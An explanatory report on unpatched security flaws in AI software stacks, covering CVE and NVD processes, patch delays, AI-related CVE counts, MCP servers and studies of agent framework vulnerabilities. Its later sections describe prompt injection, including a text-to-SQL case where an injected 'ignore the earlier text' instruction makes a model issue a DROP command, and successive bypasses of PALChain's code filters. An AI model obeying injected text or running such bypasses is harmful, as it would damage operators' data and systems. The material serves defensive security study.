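# Unpatched vulnerabilities in AI infrastructure

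## How a known flaw stays in an AI system

An unpatched vulnerability is a security flaw that remains in a running installation after the software's developers have released a version that fixes it. AI systems contain many of them. A chatbot or coding agent consists mostly of ordinary software that outside developers wrote and published online, with the model as one component among dozens, and that software has the same kinds of flaws as any other. Attackers use these flaws to take over machines, steal credentials or read private data, and they have already targeted servers running Langflow, a visual tool for building AI agents.

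### The layers of an AI stack

An AI stack is all the software that an AI application runs on. The bottom layer consists of the driver for the graphics processor (GPU), usually Nvidia's, and CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running general calculations on its chips. The next layer is the machine-learning libraries. PyTorch and TensorFlow do the numerical work, and Hugging Face's transformers downloads and loads published models. A model server, such as vLLM or Ollama, keeps a model in memory and answers requests over a network. An agent framework, such as LangChain or LlamaIndex, lets the model choose and call tools, for instance to search a database or run code. The application itself is the top layer. The ML pipeline runs alongside these layers and is the software that prepares data, trains a model, stores it and serves it. It often includes MLflow, which records training runs and stores the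 resulting models. Companies can also rent several layers at once from a cloud service such as Amazon SageMaker, which patches some of them and leaves the company to patch the rest.

Much AI infrastructure software is new. For *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 688 public code repositories of reusable AI infrastructure, including 373 for agent orchestration and 149 for serving and running models. Developers created 124 of these projects in 2023, 262 in 2025 and 148 in the first three months of 2026. The projects also resemble one another, including in their flaws. Among 18 projects with published vulnerabilities, five had the same kind of fault in the code that loads models.

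### The basic terms

A publicly known flaw normally has a number in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue. Vendors, open-source projects, research groups and services that pay for bug reports can be authorised to assign these numbers, according to *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A published entry needs only the number, a prose description and one public reference. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards institute NIST runs, lists every CVE and adds a severity score and the affected products to many of them.

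The score follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and runs from 0 to 10. A score from 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and a score of 9.0 or above is critical. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". The NVD rates only the innate features of the flaw, so the score is the same for a server open to the internet and an offline laptop. Where a vendor publishes no details, NVD staff assume the worst and assign a 10.0, so the maximum score sometimes reflects a lack of information.

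CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers have used. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that someone has used it in an attack, and there is a clear remedy. An attack on a honeypot (a decoy that researchers set up to attract attackers) counts as evidence, but scanning for the flaw or publishing a demonstration does not.

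Remote code execution means that an attacker can run their own commands on someone else's machine over a network. In AI software, attackers often do this through unsafe deserialization, which is loading saved data in a way that lets the data run code. Many model files use pickle, Python's traditional format for saved objects. A pickle file can contain instructions that Python executes while rebuilding the object, so loading an untrusted model can run an attacker's code. Dong and colleagues describe such a flaw (CVE-2025-53002) in LLaMA-Factory, a popular tool for fine-tuning models. A user could enter the location of an adapter, a small file of additional model weights, and the tool would fetch the file and open it with PyTorch's loading function without a safety check. The researchers then found the same weakness in ms-swift, another fine-tuning tool, which called the same function through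 different code.

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places text where a model will read it, such as in a web page or an email, and the model follows it as if the user had written it. Models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so no upgrade fully removes the weakness. Developers can fix flaws in the code around the model, such as a framework that executes whatever the model writes, and these flaws do get CVE numbers.

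### The path of a fix

A fix takes seven steps to protect anyone, and a delay at any of them can hold up the rest. Somebody reports the flaw, the developers correct the code, and they release a new version. An advisory then informs the public, and the maintainers of dependent packages allow the new version. Finally, the operator rebuilds the container image (a packaged copy of the application with all its libraries) and deploys it.

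A flaw can exist for years before anyone reports it. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the code of 52 open-source language models and 890 known flaws in the Python packages they use. Half of the flaws went undisclosed for more than 56.2 months, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. AI-assisted bug hunting is now shortening this wait, which gives everyone more flaws to repair. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the number of new CVE entries for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, according to the security company VulnCheck. The tracker CVE.ICU had counted 48,150 for all of 2025.

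Developers usually release a fix before a flaw is published. The best evidence comes from outside AI, because it dates each step separately. In *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the order of events for 593 CVEs in Java packages and found that about 82% had a fixed release before the NVD published the flaw. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) gives 83.1% for JavaScript packages. The figure is lower for the packages in the language-model study, where 68.9% of flaws had a fix before disclosure and 28% got one afterwards, with a median wait of 25 days. Low-severity flaws account for much of the difference, and TensorFlow's developers dealt with 117 of those in a single release. Based on the study's percentages, excluding low-severity flaws reduces the share fixed after disclosure to about 18%, the same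 as in Java.

A fix can also be public but unreleased. In 66 of the Java cases, the fixed code was already in the repository when the NVD entry appeared, but no release contained it. Attackers can read repositories too, and Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that Google's threat researchers see attackers getting better at using AI to examine patches and exploit critical bugs.

The advisory matters because many fixes are not labelled as security fixes. Hasan and colleagues classed 43% of the fixes in their full set of 832 CVEs as silent, because nothing in the change or its links mentioned a vulnerability. Guidelines for coordinated disclosure recommend this silence to avoid alerting attackers early, but it also keeps operators unaware. Advisories have also become less detailed. After CVE submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April the NVD would prioritise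 only selected CVEs when adding scores and product lists. According to The Hacker News (2026), these are CVEs in the KEV catalogue, in software that the federal government uses, or in software that a presidential order defines as critical. Flaws in a year-old agent framework may well meet none of these criteria, so a scanner that relies on the NVD's product lists could miss them, though many scanners also use other databases.

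The longest delays come next, among the dependencies. A program names the packages it needs, called direct dependencies, and these bring in others, called transitive dependencies. It can pin a package to one exact version or accept a range. Pinning makes the program behave the same way every time, but it also keeps any flaw in that version in place. The code of the language model StarCoder, for example, pinned transformers to version 4.28.1, which Liu and colleagues list as vulnerable. They found known flaws in 19.8% of exact pins and 28.5% of loose ranges. The figure for ranges overstates their risk, since they counted a range as vulnerable if any version in it was, and a fresh installation usually picks the newest. *PyPitfall* (2025) reports that, of 378,573 packages in PyPI, Python's public package index, 4,655 have requirements that force the user to install a version with a known flaw,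 and 141,044 merely allow one.

Upgrading to a fixed version often takes more than changing one digit. Researchers at Snyk, a security company that sells tools for this work, analysed its customers' scans from April to September 2026. They report in *VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026) that 94% of findings had a known fixed version, but customers had resolved only about 10%. Most of the flawed packages were transitive dependencies, and about a quarter of the fixes required a new major version, which developers reserve for changes likely to break other people's code. Programmers therefore have good reason to fear breakage, and they gave that fear as their reason for not upgrading in a survey summarised in *See to Believe* (2024).

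GPUs add a constraint on updates that a web shop does not have. Each PyTorch release works with particular versions of CUDA, and each of those needs a sufficiently recent driver, which is installed on the host machine rather than in the container. A team that wants a newer PyTorch may have to ask whoever runs the cluster for a driver upgrade, which interrupts every job on the machine. A new version can also change a model's results. If a library adds the same numbers in a different order, it rounds them differently, and a revised tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the pieces a model processes) can alter the input. The effect is usually tiny, but a bank with a validated credit model has to repeat its tests to confirm that, and it may decide that a flaw in a component it hardly uses does not justify the work.

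In the Java study, upgrades made after a vulnerability was disclosed came a median of 88.1 days later. Nearly all of that time passed before anyone proposed the change, and proposals were typically merged within a week. Only 7% of the proposals in a sample mentioned the vulnerability, so most projects seem to have received the fix by accident during routine updates. Where projects used Dependabot, a GitHub service that proposes new versions automatically, the median delay after release was 10.4 days, compared with 110.6 days without it. Careful projects are also more likely to use Dependabot, which may explain part of the difference. For language-model repositories, Liu and colleagues report a median of only 11 days, but this covers only updates marked as security-related, and just 9 of the 52 projects had any security-related changes. Both studies also leave out upgrades that never happened.

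To apply a fix, the operator has to build a new image. *ML in a Box* (Jebari, Ksontini and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,993 build recipes from open-source machine-learning projects and found that the images averaged 10.27 gigabytes and took 8.84 minutes to build. That build time is unlikely to deter anyone, but rebuilding doesn't always remove the flaw. Docker, the usual build tool, builds images in layers and reuses every stored layer whose inputs have not changed. If the list of requirements is the same as last month, Docker may reuse the packages it installed then. A team can therefore rebuild daily and keep shipping a flawed library, even though the version range in its requirements permits the fixed one. Images also inherit software from a parent image. *Docker under Siege* (2025) cites research in which about 70% of images were built on an outdated parent, with a median lag of more than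 five months.

Deployment is the last step. A running program keeps the old library in memory until it restarts, and operators will not restart a three-week training run to fix a medium-severity flaw. Servers for notebooks, the interactive pages in which data scientists try out code, can stay unpatched even longer. The project ends, its author changes jobs, and the server stays on because nobody knows whether something still needs it. No build process covers the machine, and its alerts go to a mailbox no one reads.

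Some delay is deliberate, so an open alert does not by itself prove neglect. In June 2026, CISA ordered US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer work on lower-risk ones (CISA, 2026). This is a sensible use of scarce time because attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, according to a VulnCheck estimate cited in Cornelißen.

### An invented example

Suppose a company runs a support chatbot that depends on 5 packages directly and 60 transitively. One of the transitive packages, which unpacks uploaded files, has a flaw that allows remote code execution. The chatbot's agent framework depends on that package and requires a version below 3.0. All names, numbers and dates in this example are invented.

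| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | The chatbot goes into service with version 2.4 of the flawed package | – |
| 2 March | A researcher reports the flaw privately | 56 |
| 16 March | The package's developers correct the code | 14 |
| 20 March | They release version 3.0.1 | 4 |
| 27 March | An advisory appears, with a CVE number | 7 |
| 8 May | The framework's developers permit version 3 | 42 |
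| 12 June | The company upgrades the framework, after retesting the chatbot's answers | 35 |
| 16 June | It builds a new container image | 4 |
| 30 June | It deploys the image | 14 |

The chatbot was exposed for 176 days, and for the last 95 of them anyone could read about the flaw. The other 64 packages were sound throughout. For 42 days after the advisory, the company could only switch off file uploads or force an upgrade to a version that the framework did not support. The company was responsible for the remaining 53 days of delay. A researcher who studied the company's code repository would record an upgrade on 12 June, 84 days after the fix was released, but would miss the next 18 days, when customers were still using a chatbot that ran on the old image.

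### Unpatched, unfixed and misconfigured

The flaw in the example was unfixed until 20 March because its developers had not released a working fix, so the company could not have upgraded. From 20 March to 30 June a fix was available, but the chatbot was unpatched. Operators can correct an unpatched installation by upgrading. When a flaw is unfixed, the developers have to produce the fix, and operators have to block the affected function, isolate the machine or stop using the product. A flaw that attackers use before a fix exists is called a zero-day. In the language-model study, 3.1% of flaws were never fixed, mostly in less popular packages.

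Updating software does not fix insecure settings. A model server that accepts requests from the whole internet without a password is exposed whatever version it runs, until the operator changes the configuration. The distinction between a setting and a flaw is less clear when the insecure setting is the default, because developers sometimes treat that as a flaw, give it a CVE number and change it in the next release. Reports on AI security often discuss insecure settings alongside unpatched flaws. Help Net Security's *99.9% of fixable AI vulnerabilities remain unpatched* covers a survey by the cloud-security company Orca that also lists public endpoints, weak authentication and excessive permissions, but the percentage in the headline refers only to alerts for which a fix was available. Malicious packages, which attackers publish to do harm, are a different problem, because the newest version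 may be the dangerous one.

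## What the vulnerability databases record

The CVE catalogue has no field that marks a flaw as belonging to AI software, so anyone counting such flaws has to sort the entries first. Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues did this for TrendAI, the AI security business of Trend Micro, in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*. On 28 January 2026 they queried a database of 330,239 CVEs. A keyword filter picked out the entries that might concern AI, and a language model then checked each one, gave it a confidence score and assigned it to one or more of eight categories. This left 6,086 AI-related entries from 2018 to 2025, including 2,130 from 2025. Their notes on the method give no error rate for either step.

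| Year | All CVEs | AI-related CVEs | AI share | AI-related CVEs scored 7.0 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 18,672 | 178 | 0.95% | 1 |
| 2019 | 19,200 | 201 | 1.05% | 3 |
| 2020 | 19,776 | 194 | 0.98% | 20 |
| 2021 | 22,304 | 539 | 2.42% | 125 |
| 2022 | 26,491 | 569 | 2.15% | 134 |
| 2023 | 29,357 | 692 | 2.36% | 185 |
| 2024 | 40,844 | 1,583 | 3.87% | 484 |
| 2025 | 48,164 | 2,130 | 4.42% | 641 |

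In 2025 AI-related entries grew by 34.6%, about twice as fast as CVEs overall (17.9%). Some smaller categories grew much faster. Entries on agentic AI, in which a model acts on its own through tools, rose from 74 to 263, and entries on MCP servers rose from none to 95.

### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to tools and data, which Anthropic published in November 2024. An MCP server is a program, often a small one, that offers tools such as searching a database or reading files. When an AI application connects to the server, it receives a list of the tools, with a description of each and the inputs it needs, and gives this list to the model. To use a tool, the model writes a request with the tool's name and inputs, and the application sends it to the server. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the application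 adds to the text that the model reads next.

The vulnerability is often in the code that handles inputs. For example, a tool might look up a file by inserting its name into a command line. If the server does not check the name, an attacker can hide a second command inside it, and the server will run both. This decades-old flaw is called command injection. With MCP, the model supplies the file name, so an attacker may not need access to the server. A prompt injection in a web page the model reads could be enough. Girnus and colleagues report that injection flaws account for more than 60% of MCP vulnerabilities.

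The number of MCP entries is unreliable. The category has 102 entries, with 95 from 2025 and none from 2024, so the other seven would have to date from before the protocol existed. The classifier probably mistook something else for MCP. The count also misses many flawed servers because they have no CVE entry. TrendAI's *Hunt Them All* used AI to search more than 19,000 MCP server repositories for flaws and estimated that between 600 and 1,650 of them contain exploitable ones. The range is wide because most of the AI's findings were false alarms or harmless, and only 4.1% were exploitable.

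### What the total contains

Just over half of the 6,086 entries (3,127, or 51.4%) concern GPUs and other AI hardware, mainly Nvidia's drivers, CUDA and the software for its DGX servers. These are part of the AI stack, and a driver flaw can let an attacker break out of a container and take over the whole machine. But the same drivers run on gaming PCs and film studios' workstations, and a reader who hears of 6,000 AI vulnerabilities is more likely to think of chatbots. Excluding hardware leaves 2,959 entries. The growth rates in Girnus and colleagues' forecast imply about 909 hardware entries in 2025, compared with 756 for language-model tools, although they write that flaws in language-model tools "now dominate".

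The severity figures are incomplete because only 3,257 of the entries have a score under CVSS version 3, the version TrendAI used. Of these, 1,593 are high or critical, which is 48.9% of the scored entries and 26.2% of all entries. (One line in the TrendAI report mistakenly gives 26.2% as the share of scored entries.) The true share could be anywhere from 26.2%, if none of the unscored flaws are high or critical, to 73%, if all of them are. The percentages for single categories also appear to be shares of all entries, including unscored ones. Only 18% of hardware entries are high or critical, against 45.1% for language-model tools, but some of that gap may come from missing scores.

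The number of severe entries rose by 32% in 2025, about as fast as the total, while the number of critical ones fell from 141 to 124. The figures for that year therefore do not show AI flaws becoming more dangerous on average. The longer trend is harder to judge. Only one of the 178 entries from 2018 counts as severe. Hardware flaws dominated that year, and missing scores are a more likely explanation than a lack of serious driver flaws.

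Counts also depend on how hard people look for vulnerabilities. AI-related entries nearly tripled in 2021, from 194 to 539, because Google audited TensorFlow systematically. TrendAI's researchers call this spike artificial and describe the growth since 2024 as structural, because it extends across many products. The distinction is fair, but interest in these products has also grown. In 2025 the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin included AI infrastructure as a category for the first time, and Girnus and colleagues expect more findings as a result. TrendAI also contributes to the number it reports, crediting its own bug hunters with 21 CVEs in AI infrastructure.

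### Other ways of counting

The academic study *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) used GitHub's advisory database, which covers packages from public registries such as PyPI. The researchers searched advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 for words such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain", and found 295. They then read the documentation of all 133 affected packages. Thirty-three packages, with 35 advisories, had nothing to do with language models, so the keyword search had misclassified about 12% of the advisories. TrendAI's second step should catch many errors of this kind, but without a published error rate nobody outside the company can tell how many.

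GitHub's severity data is also more complete, since every advisory in the set has a rating. About 65% are rated high or critical, well above TrendAI's 48.9%, though the two sets only partly overlap and GitHub's doesn't cover graphics drivers.

Shifat and colleagues found no new class of coding error in the advisories. The most common errors were code injection, command injection and unsafe deserialization. The standard weakness labels leave out the model's role, however, so a search by label would miss it. For example, one advisory lists a flaw in spacy-llm, a language-processing package, as code injection, although an attacker could reach it through the templates the package uses to build prompts. The researchers read 100 advisories by hand and judged that prompt injection played a part in 18% and excessive permissions for the model in 20%.

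Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used language-model agents to sort the CVE list from 2021 to 2025, with one agent critiquing another's choices. He separated flaws in the AI supply chain from adversarial attacks on models, which TrendAI's total combines. A catalogue of only AI vulnerabilities would not need this sorting, but the existing one, the AI Vulnerability Database, relies on volunteers and is very small. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that it shows 13 vulnerabilities for 2022 and 27 for 2023.

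None of these counts measures how many machines run a flawed version. A single CVE in a widely installed library can matter more than a hundred in software that hardly anyone uses. TrendAI scanned the internet separately to find exposed servers.

### The surge of 2026

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a November study with three authors at NIST, analysed more than 300,000 CVE records and counted 89,749 new ones in the first ten months of 2026, against 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly figure rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. The ten-month total already exceeded a mid-year forecast of roughly 66,000 for all of 2026, which was itself 46% above the original forecast, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026).

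Direct evidence links only a small part of the increase to AI-assisted bug hunting, the most obvious possible cause. Lbath and colleagues found 268 records in 2025 and 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026 that credit an AI system with finding the flaw. That is between 2.4% and 2.8% of all records in each quarter. This share is a minimum, because most records name no tool and only 43% name a finder at all. AI-credited records would be about 6% of those that name a finder. In a separate count, VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives 1,061 CVEs found with AI tools.

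The indirect evidence is stronger. The number of records that vendors and projects issued for their own software grew by a factor of 2.8 in 2026, after growing by a factor of no more than 1.3 in any year since 2019. Records from outside researchers and bug bounty programmes grew by a factor of only 1.6. Vendors already had access to their own code, so something must have made searching it more productive or more urgent. Lbath and colleagues suggest that language models did. Two other findings are consistent with that explanation. Where the researchers could date the faulty code, severe flaws at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often from July to October as in 2025. Epoch AI (2026) also counted around 2,500 high and critical CVEs from notable organisations in July, about five times the highest monthly count before Anthropic announced its bug-finding model Claude Mythos Preview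 in April.

Other causes have certainly contributed. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* plots monthly CVE counts since 2017 and finds that growth had already sped up in October 2022, before AI tools could have caused it. APNIC also mentions changes in how organisations report flaws. Two thirds of the 2026 increase came from six issuers (GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft), so a change of practice at a few of them could change the total. The share of high and critical records rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% from July to October 2026, but this doesn't show how much AI contributed, because the AI-credited records were about as severe as the others from the same issuers.

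Lbath and colleagues therefore do not estimate AI's overall contribution, which they write "remains to be determined". Their evidence makes it likely that AI caused much of the surge, particularly in vendors' own code. The 2.4% to 2.8% figure measures only how often people credited an AI system, not AI's actual share.

### AI-related entries in 2026

Before most of this happened, Girnus and colleagues forecast between 2,800 and 3,600 AI-related CVEs for 2026, which was probably too low. The security company Kaspersky recorded 935 vulnerabilities in AI and language-model services in the second quarter alone, 119 of them critical (*The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold*, 2026). TrendAI had expected 900 to 1,300 in its category of language-model tools for the whole year.

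The two companies count differently, so this is only a rough test. Kaspersky's figure was ten times its figure for the last quarter of 2025, so the earlier figure must have been about 94. TrendAI counted an average of 189 vulnerabilities per quarter in 2025 for language-model tools and 532 for everything related to AI. Kaspersky evidently covered fewer products or caught fewer entries in 2025, yet its 2026 figure still exceeded TrendAI's expectations. It also uses more sources. Kaspersky's *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026* (2026) explains that the company's database combines CVEs with GitHub's advisories and BDU, a Russian vulnerability database.

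OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that people run on their own computers, received over 200 CVEs in that quarter, equal to more than a fifth of Kaspersky's total. As with TensorFlow in 2021, the number was high partly because many people were using OpenClaw and many were looking for its flaws.

Applying AI software's 2025 share of 4.42% to all records published by October gives a rough estimate of almost 4,000 AI-related entries, already more than the top of TrendAI's range. The share may have fallen, though, since much of the surge came from issuers such as Oracle and the Linux kernel.

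### Entries without scores or versions

The same surge has overwhelmed the NIST staff who make CVE entries usable. They used to "enrich" each new entry for the NVD. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* describes how an analyst reads the references, assigns a weakness type and, where needed, a severity score, and then lists the affected products and versions in a standard format called Common Platform Enumeration (CPE). A colleague checks the result before publication.

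On 15 April 2026, NIST said it had enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but had still fallen behind. The backlog dated from early 2024, and submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). The problem has since worsened. NIST enriched about 3,500 CVEs a month in 2025, about a fifth of the number published in October 2026.

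NIST still lists every CVE but now enriches the priority ones first, and it aims to enrich KEV entries within one business day. It moved backlogged entries published before 1 March 2026 to a "Not Scheduled" category. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the issuer had provided one, and it re-examines a changed entry only if it knows the change affects the enrichment data. It acknowledges that the criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, and anyone can request enrichment by email.

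It is unclear how much AI software gets priority as critical software. The definition includes programs that run with elevated privileges, so a GPU driver seems to fit. It also includes programs with "direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources", which could cover most model servers or few of them, depending on how broadly one reads it. A flaw outside the criteria would move to the front of the queue once attackers exploited it and CISA added it to the KEV catalogue.

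Scanners rely mainly on the product list. A typical scanner inventories installed software and compares each name and version with the lists in a vulnerability database. Suppose a company runs version 1.4 of a model server, and a new CVE entry describes a flaw in every version before 1.5, but only in prose. A person reading the entry would see the problem at once, but a scanner that depends on CPE data would have nothing to match and would raise no alert, just as if the server were safe. An automated search can therefore miss a flaw that has been public for months, which makes it harder to monitor AI systems inside a company.

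A missing score does less damage, because the alert still appears. But many companies set deadlines by severity, such as 30 days for anything rated 7.0 or above, and a flaw without a rating triggers no deadline. Someone has to read the entry and decide how urgent it is, or it stays at the bottom of the list. Missing weakness types mostly hinder research. TrendAI's ranking of common AI flaws is based on only 11% of its entries, because just 664 of the 6,086 have a weakness type. In Kaspersky's figures for AI products, "undetermined" has been the most frequent type in every quarter since the start of 2025.

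Other sources fill some of the gaps. Issuers can supply scores and version ranges themselves, and CISA adds scores to some records. GitHub's advisories include their own severity ratings and affected versions, which helps with the many AI libraries that developers install from PyPI or npm. Graphics drivers, desktop agents and commercial AI products mostly reach users in other ways, so scanners for these depend more on what the vendor publishes and on whether NIST processes the entry.

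## Studies of agent frameworks and how their flaws are fixed

A CVE entry rarely records how developers responded to a flaw or whether their fix worked, so researchers have to read the project's code and bug report discussions to find out. Shen, Dai and colleagues did this for 221 vulnerabilities in 50 open-source agent applications in *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, presented at the software engineering conference ASE in 2025. Their sample includes the agent frameworks LangChain and LlamaIndex and finished products such as MetaGPT, which writes software on request.

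The researchers searched GitHub for "llm agent", took the 100 projects with the most stars (users' public bookmarks) and added others from two curated lists. They removed duplicates, projects with fewer than 1,000 stars and projects that were not agent applications. From the remaining 123, they kept the 50 with the most stars. For each one, they searched the CVE catalogue, the project's own security advisories and its public issue tracker, where users report bugs, some of which never receive a CVE number.

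The researchers sorted the flaws by hand, partly because the official weakness labels were unreliable. The record for CVE-2024-23752, for example, gave the weakness as missing authorisation when it was really code injection, and some records had no label. They merged 58 labels into 14 types. The ten most common were:

| Type | What an attacker can do | Flaws | Mean CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | Run their own code inside the application | 48 | 9.24 |
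| Path traversal | Reach files outside the permitted folder | 39 | 8.15 |
| Faulty login or permission checks | Act as another user or an administrator | 35 | 7.50 |
| Server-side request forgery | Make the server fetch addresses that outsiders cannot reach | 20 | 7.41 |
| Cross-site scripting | Run a script in another user's browser | 20 | 6.73 |
| Denial of service | Crash or overload the application | 16 | 6.52 |
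| SQL injection | Change the commands that go to a database | 15 | 8.70 |
| Cross-site request forgery | Send requests in a logged-in user's name | 8 | 7.90 |
| Command injection | Run operating-system commands | 7 | 8.32 |
| Exposure of private information | Read data meant for others | 6 | 7.76 |

Code injection is the most common type of flaw and the most severe. Many agents run code that the model writes, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet, and an attacker can use the same feature to run malicious code. The 221 flaws have a mean severity score of 7.89, and 74.1% are rated high or critical.

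### Flaws specific to agents

Shen and colleagues class 82 of the flaws (37.1%) as specific to agents, because attackers must exploit them through something other programs lack, such as the prompt or the model. The other 139 are of kinds that web developers already know. The largest group, 95 flaws, is in the user interface, and these flaws have much the same causes as those in other web applications.

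In 52 of the 82 agent-specific flaws, the application passes the model's output to a tool without checking it. This is the most common cause in the whole study and accounts for most of the 68 flaws in tools. In most of the other 16, the application passes a user's input to a tool unchecked. Of the remaining 30 agent-specific flaws, 12 are in retrieval, which finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Seven are in the code that interprets the model's replies, five in the handling of prompts and three in the handling of the model itself. In the other three, a user's browser runs a malicious script that the model wrote.

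Some of the retrieval flaws are agent-specific only because of where they occur in the code. For example, a LlamaIndex function for searching documents in DuckDB, a small database program, inserted the user's search text directly into an SQL command (CVE-2024-11958). An attacker could use this to take over the machine without involving the model. Causes that involve the model's output account for 63 flaws, or 28.5% of the total.

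Retrieval also lets people attack an application without contacting it. LangChain's SitemapLoader reads a website's sitemap, a file that lists the site's pages, and copies those pages into the agent's collection of documents. An attacker who controls the website can add to the sitemap an address inside the network of the company running the agent. The loader then fetches that page, and anyone who can question the agent may be able to read it. Investigators will find little trace of the attacker, who only edited a file on another website.

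### The text-to-SQL flaw in LlamaIndex

LlamaIndex has a module that lets people question a database in plain English. It inserts the user's question into a prompt, along with a description of the tables and the name of the database's SQL dialect. The module then extracts the SQL query from the model's reply and runs it.

If a user asks for the total sales of each product, the model writes a SELECT query, which only reads data. But if a user types an instruction to ignore the earlier text and delete a table, the model may write a DROP command. The module will run it because no code between the model and the database checks what the command does. This flaw is CVE-2024-23751. The same mistake leads to code injection in tools that run Python and to server-side request forgery in tools that fetch web pages.

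In the standard defence against SQL injection, programmers write the query themselves and leave marked gaps for the user's values, so the database never treats a value as a command. This would fix the DuckDB flaw, but it doesn't help with text-to-SQL, where the model writes the entire query. The developers could allow only SELECT queries, but these can still read another customer's records. A more reliable defence is to connect through a database account that can read only the records the user is allowed to see. LlamaIndex's developers can't set up that account because they don't know who the users are or which records belong to them.

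### How often repairs worked

Developers mitigated 159 of the 221 flaws, 133 of them within 60 days. The median time to mitigation was 11 days and the mean was 30.3. A quarter took 50 days or longer, and the slowest took 209. The other 62 flaws (28.1%) had no mitigation when Shen and colleagues checked. For 52 of these, the developers ignored or rejected the report, and for the other 10 they acknowledged a risk but changed nothing.

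The 11-day median excludes the 62 flaws that developers never mitigated. If those count as longer waits, the median for all 221 flaws is between 11 and 50 days. The researchers also count a warning in the documentation as mitigation, so a quick mitigation did not always fix the flaw.

The researchers therefore checked whether each mitigation worked. Of the 159 attempts, 104 closed the flaw completely and 12 closed it as long as users configured the software correctly. They count these 116 (73.0%) as effective. The other 43 left the flaw open to attack. Together with the 62 flaws that had no mitigation, this left 105, nearly half the total, unfixed even for an operator who installed every update.

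That is far more than the 3.1% in Liu and colleagues' study, partly because Shen and colleagues included reports that developers disputed, some of which may not describe real vulnerabilities.

The most common repair was a filter that rejects dangerous input, which developers used for 93 flaws. They replaced the code with a safer design for 34, added a warning for 25, removed the feature for 13, moved the code to an experimental package for 12 and isolated it from the rest of the system for 2. Some flaws received more than one type of repair. Of the 43 repairs that failed, 24 were filters that attackers could bypass, so roughly three quarters of the 93 filters worked. In another 17 failures, the developers had only issued a warning or moved the code.

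Filters work well against flaws such as path traversal, because a program can work out a file's full location and refuse anything outside one folder. Model output is much harder to filter. Repairs failed for 24 (46%) of the 52 flaws in which model output reaches a tool unchecked, compared with 19 (11%) of the other 169.

### Three rounds of filters in PALChain

LangChain's developers tried several times to filter model output in PALChain, a module that answers logic and arithmetic questions. The model writes a short Python program, and PALChain runs it to get the answer. The original version ran whatever the model wrote, and researchers reported that an attacker could use it to execute operating-system commands (CVE-2023-36258). The developers then added a filter that examined the program's structure before PALChain ran it. The filter could block import statements, which load other Python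 modules, and it rejected four function names, including "exec" and "eval".

Researchers soon got past the filter with a built-in function that loads modules just as an import statement does (CVE-2023-44467), and the developers added its name to the list. The researchers next used introspection, Python's ability to examine its own objects. A program can start from an empty piece of text, look up its type, move from there to the other types in memory and eventually reach a function that runs commands. The developers blocked the attribute names that such programs use, but other routes remained.

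During this last round, a developer decided to rename the proposed change, writing, "I don't think we can claim that it fixes arbitrary code execution". The developer argued that a list of forbidden operations can never guarantee safety, because it stops only the tricks that somebody has already thought of. A short enough list of permitted operations could guarantee safety, but PALChain could then solve only the problems its developers had foreseen, and people use a model to write programs because they cannot foresee every problem.

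LangChain also moved PALChain to a separate package, langchain-experimental, where it said contributors could share ideas without anyone mistaking them for production-ready code. Shen and colleagues describe the move as a compromise between security and functionality. LangChain's last round of filtering came after it announced the package, so the move did not end the bypasses. It presumably reduced the number of people at risk, since users of the main package no longer got the module by default.

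### Feature or flaw

Some developers reply to such reports that their product is meant to run code and that users are responsible for deploying it safely. CVE-2024-42835, for example, allows Python code to run through a Langflow component. A Langflow developer answered that a security update to the component was not worthwhile because, even with a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code), "there are too many ways to escape it". The developer added that administrators should not let any client execute code.

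LlamaIndex's developers took a similar view of the text-to-SQL flaw. "There will ALWAYS be exploits when you have something like text to SQL", one of them wrote, and the project's security policy generally excludes SQL vulnerabilities from bug bounties and CVE numbers. A MetaGPT developer called a report about code execution reasonable "in a certain sense" but noted that a fix would reduce functionality. MetaGPT has to run the programs it writes in order to test them. If a customer orders a disk cleanup tool, the test has to delete files, which would be hard to distinguish from an attack with a filter.

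These replies have considerable merit. Nobody considers a command line vulnerable for running the commands its owner types. PALChain's history supports the claim that filters cannot make arbitrary code safe, and only the operator knows what data is on the machine and who should have access to it.

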